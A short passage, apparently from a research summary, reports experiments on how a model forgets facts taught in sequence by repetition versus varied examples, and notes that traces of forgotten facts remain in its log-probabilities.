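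O'Neill and colleagues also taught a model 20 facts one after another. At the end, it answered 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts correctly if it had learned them all by repetition, and 46 per cent if it had learned them all from varied examples. A further experiment showed that the difference came from how the later facts were taught. The model's accuracy on an earlier fact was 8 to 9 per cent when it learned ten later facts by repetition and 44 to 48 per cent when it learned them from varied examples, regardless of how it had learned the earlier one.

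The models retained traces of the lost facts. In 54 cases, a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact it had been taught. Learning the fact had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and a median of 69 per cent of that increase remained. The same could be true when researchers try to remove a fact and the model then fails every question about it.
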